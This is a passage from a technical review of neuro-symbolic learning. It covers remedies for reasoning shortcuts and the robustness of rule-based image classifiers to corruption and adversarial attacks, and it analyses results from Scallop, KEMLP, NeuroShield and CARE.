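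Using one reading works almost as well here if it is the most common complete pair. Choosing each digit separately is much worse on familiar data, because it can combine digits from different plausible pairs. For the total of 8, it might combine the 7 from (7, 1) with the 7 from (1, 7) and return 14.

On shifted data, the order reverses, and choosing the digits separately gives the best results. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute this method's worse results on familiar data to strong dependencies between the digits in the training set. The model learns which digits tend to appear together, which helps with an ambiguous pair but is probably misleading when the combinations change. A system would therefore have to detect the shift before it could choose the better method.

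## Teaching and checking the intended concepts

A reasoning shortcut gives correct answers on all the training data, so more examples of the same kind cannot remove it. A remedy must add something that distinguishes the intended concepts from the wrong ones, such as concept labels, another rule, another task or a restriction on what the network can learn.

The two-digit XOR task is small enough to check every case. Each image shows a 0 or a 1, the answer is 1 if the digits differ, and the same network reads each image separately. The network can interpret the two kinds of image in only four ways.

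| Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Two-digit XOR | Labels on images of 0 | Three-digit XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Always right | Agree | Always right |
| 1 | 0 | Always right | Disagree | Always wrong |
| 0 | 0 | Wrong if the digits differ | Agree | Wrong for an odd number of 1s |
| 1 | 1 | Wrong if the digits differ | Disagree | Wrong for an even number of 1s |

The answers to the two-digit task are consistent with only two readings of the digits, the correct one and one that swaps 0 and 1. Labeling images of 0 rules out the swap, even without labels for images of 1. A three-digit task also rules it out, because each misread digit reverses the answer, so three misreadings make it wrong. A four-digit task would not help, since four reversals cancel out.

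The three-digit remedy works only if the same network reads every position. If each position had its own network, the first two networks could swap the digits while the third read them correctly, and the answers to both tasks would still be right.

### Labels, prototypes and added rules

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Training then adds this term to the loss:

$$-\sum_{i \in I} \log p(c_i = g_i \mid x)$$

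Here I is the set of labelled concepts and g_i is the true value of concept i. Labelling takes annotators' time, and a few labels may not be enough. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues point out that a flexible network that processes a whole scene at once can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong. In the worst case, every combination would need a label, which means about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts. If the network processes each object separately, a label for one object also helps wherever that kind of object appears.

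Prototypes let a system learn concepts from few labels. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the average embedding of a few labelled examples of a concept is its prototype. A new image gets the highest probability for the concept with the nearest prototype. According to the survey, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling. The proof assumes that each concept's images form a separate cluster. This may hold for digits, but it is less likely to hold for a concept such as "obstacle", which covers objects that look nothing alike.

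Adding rules does not require concept labels. In the self-driving example, a network might mistake pedestrians for red lights. A rule that red and green lights cannot be on together could expose this mistake, because a pedestrian at a green light would then produce a contradiction. The rule has no effect if the training data contain no such scene. This remedy does not work for digit addition, because any added restriction would change what addition means.

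### More tasks with the same concepts

Training on several tasks that use the same concepts leaves fewer wrong readings of those concepts, because each reading has to give correct answers on every task. How much this helps depends on the tasks. In an example from the survey, a system is trained on two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and has to predict each pair's sum and whether the first digit is larger. It can still get every answer right while reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

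Marconato and colleagues recommend predicting the sum and the product instead, and they claim that only the intended reading then remains. This is not quite right with just these two pairs, because exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. Adding the comparison rules out this exchange, so the three tasks together leave only the intended reading.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) compares DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), a system based on fuzzy logic, on more varied pairs. All three had concept F1 scores of 0% when trained on sums alone, 38% to 78% when trained on products alone, and at least 98% when trained on both. Training on both requires an extra answer for each training example, and a suitable second task may not exist.

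### Reconstruction, entropy and separate processing

A reconstruction term requires the system to redraw the input from its concepts. A second network, the decoder, receives the concepts and extra variables for style, such as the slant of a digit. The loss is high if the redrawn image differs from the original. This discourages the system from mapping different digits to the same concept, because that concept would not specify which digit to draw.

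MNIST-Half is a version of digit addition that uses only the digits 0 to 4. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) lists its training sums as 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If one network reads each digit separately, two wrong readings fit these sums. One reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, so it merges 2 and 4. The other reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2, so it merges 1 and 3. Perfect reconstruction would exclude both readings.

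*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) proposes a trainable logic layer that favours a one-to-one match between network outputs and concepts. Such a match would not exclude the XOR swap, which keeps the two digits distinct. Someone who inspects a few images can correct a swap by renaming the concepts, but renaming cannot separate digits that the network has merged.

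Reconstruction also depends on the style variables not encoding which digit is in the image. If they do encode it, the decoder can draw a perfect 4 whatever the concept is. Street scenes are harder, because redrawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background.

Entropy terms require less effort. They reward the network for using all concept values about equally often over a batch of images. This counteracts merging but does not prevent the XOR swap, which uses both values as often as the correct reading does. Entropy terms can also do harm if some concepts are rare.

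Separate processing limits what the network can learn. A network that sees all three digits of a three-digit XOR at once can assign any of four readings to each of the eight inputs without changing the answer. That allows 4^8 = 65,536 ways to get every answer right, only one of which has the intended concepts. If one network reads each digit alone, only the intended reading remains. In experiments with 30 near-perfect models of each type, all the models with joint processing had learned a shortcut, and none of those with separate processing had. On ordinary digit addition, separate processing reduced the share of models that learned a shortcut to zero, from between 83% and 100%.

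Those training sets contained every combination of digits. MNIST-Even-Odd contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of them even and eight odd, and processing the digits separately is not enough on this task. The table gives each model's concept F1 in percent, averaged over ten runs. Every model processes the digits separately.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
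| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy solves the task, and the best combination depends on the system. Entropy and labels each hardly help DeepProbLog alone, but together they raise its score to 88%. For semantic loss, adding entropy to the other two remedies lowers the score from 61.5% to 47.2%. Scores on the sums do not reveal these differences, as the semantic-loss models scored at least 99.3% on the sums in every row.

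Surprisingly, labels alone did not help DeepProbLog or LTN. Their scores are so low that the networks probably misread even the labelled digits. This may be because the experimenters tuned the training settings for accuracy on the sums, which does not measure whether the concepts are correct. A designer who adds concept labels should also reserve some for tuning.

### How few labels can settle the meaning

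If labels cost money, the designer wants to know how many are necessary. To find out, Takemura and colleagues treat the possible meanings as solutions to a set of constraints. Suppose a network sorts images into four groups, A, B, C and D, which show 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The training data establish only that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3, and each group must have a different value.

Group A can have any of the four values, and its value determines D's. Two values then remain for B, and C gets the last one, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible assignments. If an annotator labels an image from group A as 0, D must be 3 and only two assignments remain. A second label, for an image from group B, determines the values of B and C.

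One label could not have been enough, because it has only four possible values and there are eight assignments to tell apart. In general, with k wrong assignments and r possible values for each concept, the number of labels needed is at least

$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

and at most the number of groups on which the assignments disagree. Here these limits are 2 and 4. For two-digit XOR, k is 1 and r is 2, so one label is both necessary and sufficient. A practical strategy is to ask about the group with the most possible values among the remaining assignments.

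The strategy needs a list of all the possible assignments, which can be far too long. On two driving tasks, BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 assignments. Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair method that finds a wrong assignment, fixes one concept to exclude it, and repeats. It needed to fix only one or two concepts on the four tasks involving digits, but on BDD-OIA it had to label all 21 concepts. They represented the driving data with a handful of artificial samples, and real data might leave fewer assignments to rule out.

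On SDD-OIA, the repair method still failed after 100 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the method as described, since each round fixes a new concept and SDD-OIA has only 21 concepts. None of these tests involved training a network. They counted the possibilities that the rules leave open, and assumed that a network would generalise correctly from each label to the whole group.

### Keeping meanings stable over a sequence of tasks

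Systems that learn one task after another can forget concepts they had learned correctly. For example, a system might learn to judge whether two objects have the same colour, first from grey and red objects and then from green and blue ones. During the second task, its network may begin to classify grey as green and red as blue. Retraining on examples from the first task does not prevent this if the system stored only images and answers, because it still correctly answers that two grey objects have the same colour. But it will wrongly judge that a grey object and a green one have the same colour.

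Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, propose a remedy called COOL, which rehearses the concepts as well as the answers. For each stored image, the system also keeps the concept probabilities q̃ that the network gave before the new task. The loss on the stored examples becomes

$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c \mid x)\,\|\,\tilde{q}(c)\big) - \beta \log p(y \mid x; K)$$

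where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's present probabilities have moved from the stored ones. The second term is ordinary training on the answer, and α and β are weights. Rehearsal would preserve wrong concepts just as faithfully as right ones, so COOL also uses some concept labels in each task.

The benefit is clearest on new combinations. In one test, models learned sums of even digits, then sums of odd digits, and were then tested on unseen pairs such as an even digit plus an odd one. In another, they learned to compare 3D objects in five stages with different colours and shapes, and were then tested on unseen combinations of these objects. Without concept labels, accuracy on the unseen combinations was around 10% for digits and 25% for objects. Even with concept labels, a standard method that stores the old model's outputs stayed between 10% and 30%.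 COOL was about 40 percentage points better on digits and 60 on objects.

COOL achieved most of this gain with concept labels for only 1% of the training examples, about 30 per task for digits and 12 for objects. In a further test, where the training sums ruled out shortcuts and COOL used no concept labels, its accuracy over all tasks was 71.9%, compared with 68.3% for the standard method. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

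### An ensemble that disagrees where the rules leave a choice

When labels are too expensive, a system can still show which concepts its training left undetermined. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) does this with several concept extractors that all satisfy the same rules.

BEARS trains the first extractor in much the usual way. It then trains the others one at a time and rewards each for giving correct answers through concepts that differ from those of its predecessors. Extractor number t maximises

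$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The KL term rewards distance from the ensemble's average. H is the entropy, as in the loss for diffusion models. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning. Once all the extractors are trained, BEARS averages their concept probabilities.

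In the XOR task, suppose the first extractor reads a 1 followed by a 0 correctly and with certainty. If the second extractor does the same, its KL term is 0. If it swaps the digits, the average of the two extractors gives each reading a probability of 0.5, and the KL term rises to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the swap because it raises the KL term while keeping the answer right. The ensemble is then uncertain about each digit but still gives the answer "different" a probability of 1. If training included labels for images of 0, the second extractor could swap the digits only by contradicting those labels, so the two extractors would tend to agree and their average would be confident.

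The table shows calibration error on MNIST-Half in percent. An ordinary deep ensemble also combines several networks, but its training does not account for the rules.

| Method | Concepts, familiar sums | Concepts, new sums | Answers, familiar sums | Answers, new sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProbLog | 69 | 87 | 2 | 92 |
| With a deep ensemble | 64 | 77 | 1 | 83 |
| With BEARS | 37 | 38 | 9 | 39 |

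DeepProbLog's answers are well calibrated on familiar sums but its concepts are not, so confidence in an answer does not reveal a shortcut. BEARS roughly halves the calibration error of the concepts but slightly worsens calibration for familiar answers. With semantic loss, it reduces the calibration error on new sums from 88% to 37% for concepts but only from 95% to 75% for answers, so a user who looks only at the answers would still trust them far too much.

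On BDD-OIA's real dashcam images, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 84% to 58% for all concepts taken together, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts that determine whether the car may drive on or must stop. This test involved no distribution shift.

BEARS does not recover the right concept. In the XOR example, it reports that a digit could be a 0 or a 1 and provides no evidence for either. It can also miss a problem if all the extractors learn the same shortcut, since their average is then confident and wrong. A user can't tell from the averaged probabilities alone whether an image is hard to read or the rules allow it more than one meaning. BEARS may also be uncertain about a concept that the training data determine. Marconato and colleagues report high uncertainty for every digit in MNIST-Half except 0 and consider this correct. But if the training sums are those listed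 earlier and one network reads each digit separately, 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 also determine the 1, so uncertainty about the 1 would be unnecessary.

Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, and the experiments used five to ten. The extra training may be partly offset by a reduced need for labels, because the averaged probabilities indicate which labels to request. Marconato and colleagues tested this on Kandinsky, a collection of images of simple coloured shapes. They first trained DeepProbLog with labels for ten red squares, then repeatedly asked for labels on the objects with the most uncertain concepts. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries with BEARS, but levelled off at about 75% with DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, no better than choosing objects at random. Unlike the strategy of Takemura and colleagues, this one does not need a list of every possible assignment,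 because the extractors serve as a small sample of them, but it also gives no guarantee on the number of labels.

### Concept labels from a pretrained model

A vision-language model can label concepts at little cost, and its training on captioned images gives words such as "pedestrian" a meaning that does not depend on K. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to act partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks. They also warn that recent studies found these models make errors on even basic visual concepts, which would add noise to training.

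Results on three-digit addition imply that the untrained model Chen and colleagues used as VLC's extractor read about 90% of single digits correctly, if errors are independent. In traffic scenes, it never got all 21 concepts right. With 90% accuracy per concept and independent errors, it would have got about 11% of the scenes fully correct, so it was either less accurate than that or repeatedly wrong about the same concepts. Larger and newer models may do better.

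Occasional label errors matter little if the labels are only used to choose between a few possible meanings. In the XOR task, relying on one label that is 90% reliable leads to the swap 10% of the time. With five such labels and a majority vote, the risk falls below 1% if the errors are independent. Noise does more damage when the extractor has to learn every concept from these labels.

Repeated errors are worse, because more labels only reinforce them. If a vision-language model regularly mistakes brake lights for red traffic lights, the extractor will learn the same confusion from its labels. The rules may not expose the error, since a car behind brake lights often has to stop anyway. A shift in the images can also affect both the labelling model and the extractor, so their agreement on new data is weak evidence that either is right. Having people label a small set of images from the conditions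 of use would reveal such errors before the model's labels are used for training.

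## Corrupted and adversarial inputs

A system whose concepts have their intended meanings can still misread an image that fog, a poor camera or an attacker has altered. Corruption is unintentional damage, such as blur or a change of contrast. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered on purpose, usually with changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker's budget, ε, limits how far each pixel value may move on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the system's error, then moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it.

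Exact rules do not protect the concept extractor from corrupted or adversarial inputs. They can still help if a learned substitute would add its own errors, or if they let the system compare several interpretations of the same image.

### The same network with and without Scallop

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary networks with Scallop systems, which compute each answer from its k most likely proofs. For each task, both versions processed the input with the same kind of network, but the ordinary version used further trained layers to produce the answer, while the other used a Scallop program.

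In the digit tasks, the system receives two, three or five MNIST digits and adds them up or counts how many are a 3 or a 4. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the Scallop version predicts 11 concepts, such as "has wheels", and looks up the class that fits them. The leaf task works the same way, using a leaf's shape, margin and texture. In the speech task, the network predicts up to six speech sounds, and the program matches them to one of 13 words. In Pathfinder, the system determines whether a line connects two dots in a drawing.

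Richards and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the digits and 19 to the photographs and leaves, including fog, noise and blur. They also tested adversarial attacks in which the attacker knew the whole system, including the symbolic program. The perturbation budget was 0.03 for most images and 0.001 for speech. It was only 0.007 for leaves, because attacks with a budget of 0.03 defeated every leaf model completely.

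They report each result as a relative loss, the share of a model's accuracy that the corruption or attack removes. The accuracy that remains is

$$\text{accuracy under change} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{relative loss})$$

Converting relative losses to accuracies matters when two models have different accuracies on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost 19.6% of its accuracy under corruption, and Scallop with k = 1 lost 18.6%. The ordinary network still classified more of the corrupted images correctly, at 62% (0.772 × 0.804) compared with 58% (0.715 × 0.814) for Scallop. The table gives the converted accuracies in percent, with k = 3 for all the Scallop systems.

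| Task | Clean, network | Clean, Scallop | Corrupted, network | Corrupted, Scallop | Attacked, network | Attacked, Scallop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4 | 98.6 | 61.2 | 78.9 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 50.4 | 63.3 | 79.9 | 91.3 |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3 | 96.3 | 11.8 | 50.2 | 0.3 | 86.3 |
| 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5 | 98.1 | 70.4 | 83.9 | 66.9 | 89.3 |
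| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 71.3 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Leaves | 86.3 | 81.8 | 60.2 | 57.5 | 34.5 | 24.1 |
| Speech | 86.2 | 84.8 | | | 29.0 | 11.1 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6 | 73.4 | | | 20.8 | 0.7 |

The largest gap, on five-digit sums, is weak evidence about robustness because the ordinary network never learned the task. Richards and colleagues attribute this partly to an imbalance in the training data, where very high and very low sums are rare (only one combination in 100,000 adds up to 45). Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test. Both versions start at about 98%, and Scallop leads by 13 points under corruption and 22 under attack.

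The ordinary network's extra errors seem to come from its learned addition, which appears to become easier to attack as sums get longer. If misreadings are independent, Scallop's results imply that it reads about 97% of attacked digits correctly, whether the sum has two, three or five digits, so longer sums are harder for it only because they contain more digits to misread. The same calculation for the ordinary network gives 95% per digit for sums with two digits and 93% for sums with three.

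Scarce training data widens the gap between the ordinary network and Scallop on arithmetic. With 5% of the training set, the ordinary network got 17.8% of clean three-digit sums right and Scallop got 91.7%. On CIFAR-10, also with 5% of the training set, the ordinary network was ahead, at 41.1% compared with Scallop's 30.1%.

The CIFAR-10 rules are less useful because the network has to learn the concepts they use from images that may not show them. For example, an aeroplane counts as having wheels even when it is photographed in flight with them retracted. Richards and colleagues also used as few concepts as they could to distinguish the ten classes, which leaves little extra evidence for correcting a misread concept. Attacks defeated nearly every model. Richards and colleagues state that the ordinary network stayed more accurate under attack, but their figures imply an accuracy of 2.2% for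 that network and slightly higher accuracy for three of the four Scallop versions, a difference too small to have practical meaning.

On corrupted leaves, Scallop's accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 61.6% depending on k, with no consistent trend, while the ordinary network scored 60.2%. Under attack, every Scallop version was less accurate than the ordinary network. The same happened with speech, even at k = 15, where Scallop was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on clean recordings (87.7%). Under attack, its accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 29% for the ordinary network. The two speech systems were trained with different loss functions, so the rules may not fully explain the difference.

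On speech, Scallop's one benefit was a smaller accuracy gap between well-represented and less-represented groups of speakers. The gap was 2.6 points with k = 20, compared with 6.5 for the ordinary network, but it was 11.2 with k = 3.

### The Pathfinder shortcut

For Pathfinder, the network estimates the probability of a dot at each of the 1,024 pixels and of each of the 1,984 possible links between neighbouring pixels. The program then checks whether a chain of links joins two dots. The combined system's accuracy on clean drawings was about the same as the ordinary network's, which might suggest that it traced the lines.

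Richards and colleagues overlaid the predicted dots and links on the images and found a reasoning shortcut. The network predicted nearly the same links in the same place for every image, and switched a single dot on or off to make the program answer "connected" or "not connected". The program applied its rule correctly, but to a path that was not in the image.

Attacks reduced this system's accuracy to 0.7%, while the ordinary network kept 20.8%. Richards and colleagues connect the vulnerability to the shortcut, since an attacker needs to change only one dot. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an ordinary yes-or-no classifier also ends in a single output that an attacker can target. Testing it would require a Scallop system that solves Pathfinder without the shortcut, which they did not have. They do establish that explicit concepts let a person find the problem by looking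 at the intermediate output, when the accuracy score would not have revealed it.

### Calibration

Richards and colleagues measured the expected and maximum calibration error. To compute the maximum, they grouped predictions by confidence and took the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group.

On sums of two- and three-digit numbers, the expected calibration error was 1% to 2% both with and without Scallop. On five-digit sums, it was 3.0% with Scallop and 34.5% for the ordinary network, mostly because that network was so often wrong. The ordinary network was better calibrated on CIFAR-10 (12.7%, compared with 16.1% to 17.7% for Scallop) and on speech, where a larger k almost eliminated the difference. The two were about equally well calibrated on leaves.

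Scallop usually had the higher maximum error. In the five-digit counting task, its maximum error was 65% with k = 3, compared with 32% for the ordinary network, although Scallop was slightly more accurate. Richards and colleagues say this is because Scallop's output probabilities don't add up to one. Because Scallop drops all but k proofs, it can report low confidence even when every reading of an image leads to the same answer. The maximum error also ignores how many predictions a group contains, so a few such cases can determine it. A user who relies on Scallop's confidence to decide when to ask a person would therefore ask too often in these cases, which is safer than asking too rarely.

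### Several detectors for one object

In the Scallop tasks, the rules mostly turn concepts into an answer. Rules can also connect separate predictions about the same object, so one can contradict another. Suppose a few stickers make a classifier miss a stop sign. The sign still has eight sides, and in the usual set of road signs only a stop sign does, so a separate octagon detector could reveal the mistake.

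Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system called KEMLP around this idea. It has a main classifier and several auxiliary detectors. A "permissive" rule makes a detection sufficient for the answer (an octagon implies a stop sign), and a "preventative" rule makes it necessary (a stop sign implies an octagon). The rules are soft, with weights that the system learns from data. If o is the final answer, s_* the main classifier's output and s_i and s_j the detectors' outputs, all equal to 0 or 1, then

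$$P(o \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\mathbb{1}\{o = s_*\} + \sum_i w_i \mathbb{1}\{s_i \Rightarrow o\} + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{1}\{o \Rightarrow s_j\}\Big)$$

where b_o is a bias towards one answer. Suppose the biases are zero, the main classifier has a weight of 2, and two permissive rules, for the octagon and the word "STOP", have weights of 1.5 each. The attacked classifier reports no stop sign, but both detectors respond. The answer "stop sign" satisfies both rules and scores 3, while "no stop sign" agrees only with the classifier and scores 2. The probability of a stop sign is e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73, so KEMLP corrects the error.

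If the attack also makes the detector miss the octagon, the octagon rule holds for either answer and so favours neither. The scores become 3 for a stop sign and 3.5 for the classifier's wrong answer. The probability of a stop sign falls to 0.38, and KEMLP makes the same mistake as the classifier.

The defence therefore depends on the detectors not failing together. The theory in Gürel and colleagues' paper assumes that the models err independently, given the true answer and whether the image is clean or attacked. In a simplified case, the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n detectors of each kind. Let α be how often a detector supplies its evidence when that evidence is right, and f how often it does so when the evidence is wrong. With α greater than f,

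$$\text{accuracy} \geq 1 - e^{-2n(\alpha - f)^2}$$

With α = 0.8, f = 0.2 and five detectors of each kind, the accuracy is at least 97%. But if an attack fools all five on the same images, they protect no better than one. Gürel and colleagues suggest building the octagon detector with conventional image processing, which would probably have different weaknesses from a neural network.

They tested KEMLP on 12 kinds of German traffic sign. The table compares an ordinary classifier with the same classifier inside KEMLP, in percent.

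| Test images | Classifier alone | KEMLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Pixel attack, ε = 8/255 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Pixel attack, ε = 32/255 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Changed contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |
| Changed brightness | 85.5 | 89.6 |

In a test with physical attacks on stop signs, the classifier alone recognised 5% of the attacked signs, while KEMLP recognised 87.5%. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the test used about 40 images.

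KEMLP also improved classifiers that already had a defence. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, raised accuracy on the physical attacks to 50% at best, and adding KEMLP to that model raised it to 90%. The strongest versions of this training made classifiers less accurate on clean signs, but KEMLP's auxiliary detectors recovered most of the loss. With the strongest version in the pixel-attack test, clean accuracy was 74.7% without KEMLP and 91.5% with it.

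The results under attack need a large qualification because the attacks used only the main classifier. Gürel and colleagues call these attacks "whitebox", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but none targeted the octagon detector, so the test resembles the first half of the worked example. They also trained imitations of the whole pipeline and tested the original with attacks designed on the imitations. KEMLP still did better than the classifier alone, but such attacks are usually weaker than those designed on the system itself.

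Corruption affects every detector at once, so those rows test the condition more directly. The gain was only 2 points in fog but 15 when the contrast changed. Fog may hide both a sign's outline and its text, but Gürel and colleagues did not measure whether the detectors' errors coincided.

### Rules in adversarial training

*NeuroShield* is a later traffic-sign defence that adds rules to adversarial training. Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, used one shared network with separate outputs for the sign's class and for attributes such as shape, colour and icon. The main rule loss compares the probability of the class with the probabilities of its expected attributes. Leaving out small constants, it is

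$$L_{\text{joint}} = -\log \min\left(\frac{\prod_j p_j^{w_j}}{p_{\text{class}}},\; 1\right)$$

If the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, but "octagon" only 0.5 and "red" 0.8, the fraction is 0.4/0.9 when every weight is 1, and the loss is 0.81. Training can reduce the loss by raising the probabilities of the attributes or lowering the probability of the class.

The table gives accuracy in percent on all 43 kinds of sign in the German collection, with ε = 8/255. FGSM, a simpler attack than PGD, takes a single gradient step.

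| Training | Clean | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Rules only | 97.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| FGSM images | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| FGSM images and rules | 98.2 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| PGD images | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| PGD images and rules | 98.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |

Without adversarial training, the rules made the network less accurate under PGD. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are not enough on their own and present them as a complement to adversarial training. Combining the two raised accuracy under PGD by 17 points.

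That gain depends on an implausible baseline. The network trained on PGD images classified 4.5% of clean signs correctly but about 39% of attacked ones. An attacker may always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images, and something must have gone wrong in training or testing this network. Gürel and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, with the same budget, kept 93.7% clean accuracy on its 12 kinds of sign. The comparison with FGSM training is more credible, and it shows the rules adding about eight points of accuracy under PGD.

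Even that gain may not come from the logic. Training the shared network to predict attributes could produce it without the rule loss, and the paper does not compare NeuroShield with a network trained that way.

Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD attacks on NeuroShield, and describe no attack adapted to the defence. They present the rules as a filter that can expose contradictions, such as a predicted stop sign without an octagon. An adapted attack would change the class and its attributes together, so that the network predicted both a yield sign and a triangle for a stop sign. This may be easy because all the outputs share one network. Since NeuroShield's reported accuracy does not seem to rely on rejecting contradictory answers, a direct attack on the class output is a reasonable first test of that accuracy. But a convincing evaluation would also use stronger attacks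 and attacks that need no gradients, because a defence can appear robust merely by making gradients uninformative. The paper cites earlier defences that failed for this reason. A version of NeuroShield trained with FGSM at a much larger budget scored 74% against FGSM but 25% against PGD, which shows the danger of relying on a weak attack.

### Guarantees for the whole system

Certification establishes that no input change within a given limit can alter the answer. Testing cannot establish this because, however many attacks are tried, a stronger one may exist. Certifying the whole pipeline covers attacks on any combination of detectors.

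Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, certified a successor to KEMLP with randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, processes each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, no change of total size less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

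can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64. In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

CARE's rules form a Markov logic network, which, like KEMLP, gives each rule a weight. Exact computation becomes too slow with many rules, so a second neural network approximates it. For photographs of animals, CARE uses 1,590 rules, such as "a raccoon is furry", to combine a classifier for 50 species with 113 detectors for attributes and broader groups. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each system classified correctly with a certificate. For PDF files, the budget is the number of yes-or-no features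 that an attacker may change.

| Task | Budget | Best alternative | CARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 2.0 | 36.0 | 61.8 |
| Five-letter words | 0.5 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.4 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The word task is close to ideal for rules. There are only 50 possible words, and any three letters identify one, so the system can misread two letters and still recover the word. Much of CARE's advantage exists before any attack. With the same amount of noise, CARE classified 97.2% of unaltered words correctly, compared with 55.6% for the best alternative. CARE also lost a smaller share of its accuracy as the attack budget grew.

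For the PDF files, Zhang and colleagues' summary compares CARE's 54.5% with 22.6% for an ensemble of networks. Their full results also include a network that learns to predict the same features as CARE but uses no rules, and it reaches 53.8%. Nearly all of the apparent improvement at that budget therefore comes from learning the features. At budgets of five and six features, however, CARE leads this network by four to five points.

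Of these results, CARE's on traffic signs gives the most reason for caution about the stop-sign argument. CARE uses shape and content rules much like KEMLP's, yet it gains only about one point. The two papers measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are consistent with the suspicion that KEMLP's large gains depended partly on attackers not targeting the auxiliary detectors.

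### Verifying the network and the rules together

Randomised smoothing treats the system as a closed box, but Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) analyse its internal computations in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They compile the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach it to the network, and give the result to existing software for verifying networks. The software starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates the range of every later quantity, up to the final probability.

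Their driving example has two rules. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate but not both. One network detects the light and the other car, and a second chooses the action. The probability that the outputs obey the rules is

$$p = p_{\text{brake}} + p_{\text{accelerate}}\,(1 - p_{\text{red}})(1 - p_{\text{car}})$$

Suppose that, under every permitted change to an image, the probability of braking stays between 0.6 and 0.9, of accelerating between 0.1 and 0.4, of a red light between 0.3 and 0.4, and of a car between 0.1 and 0.2. Combining the least favourable limits gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. This is above the 0.5 threshold that Manginas and colleagues use, so the system passes for every permitted change.

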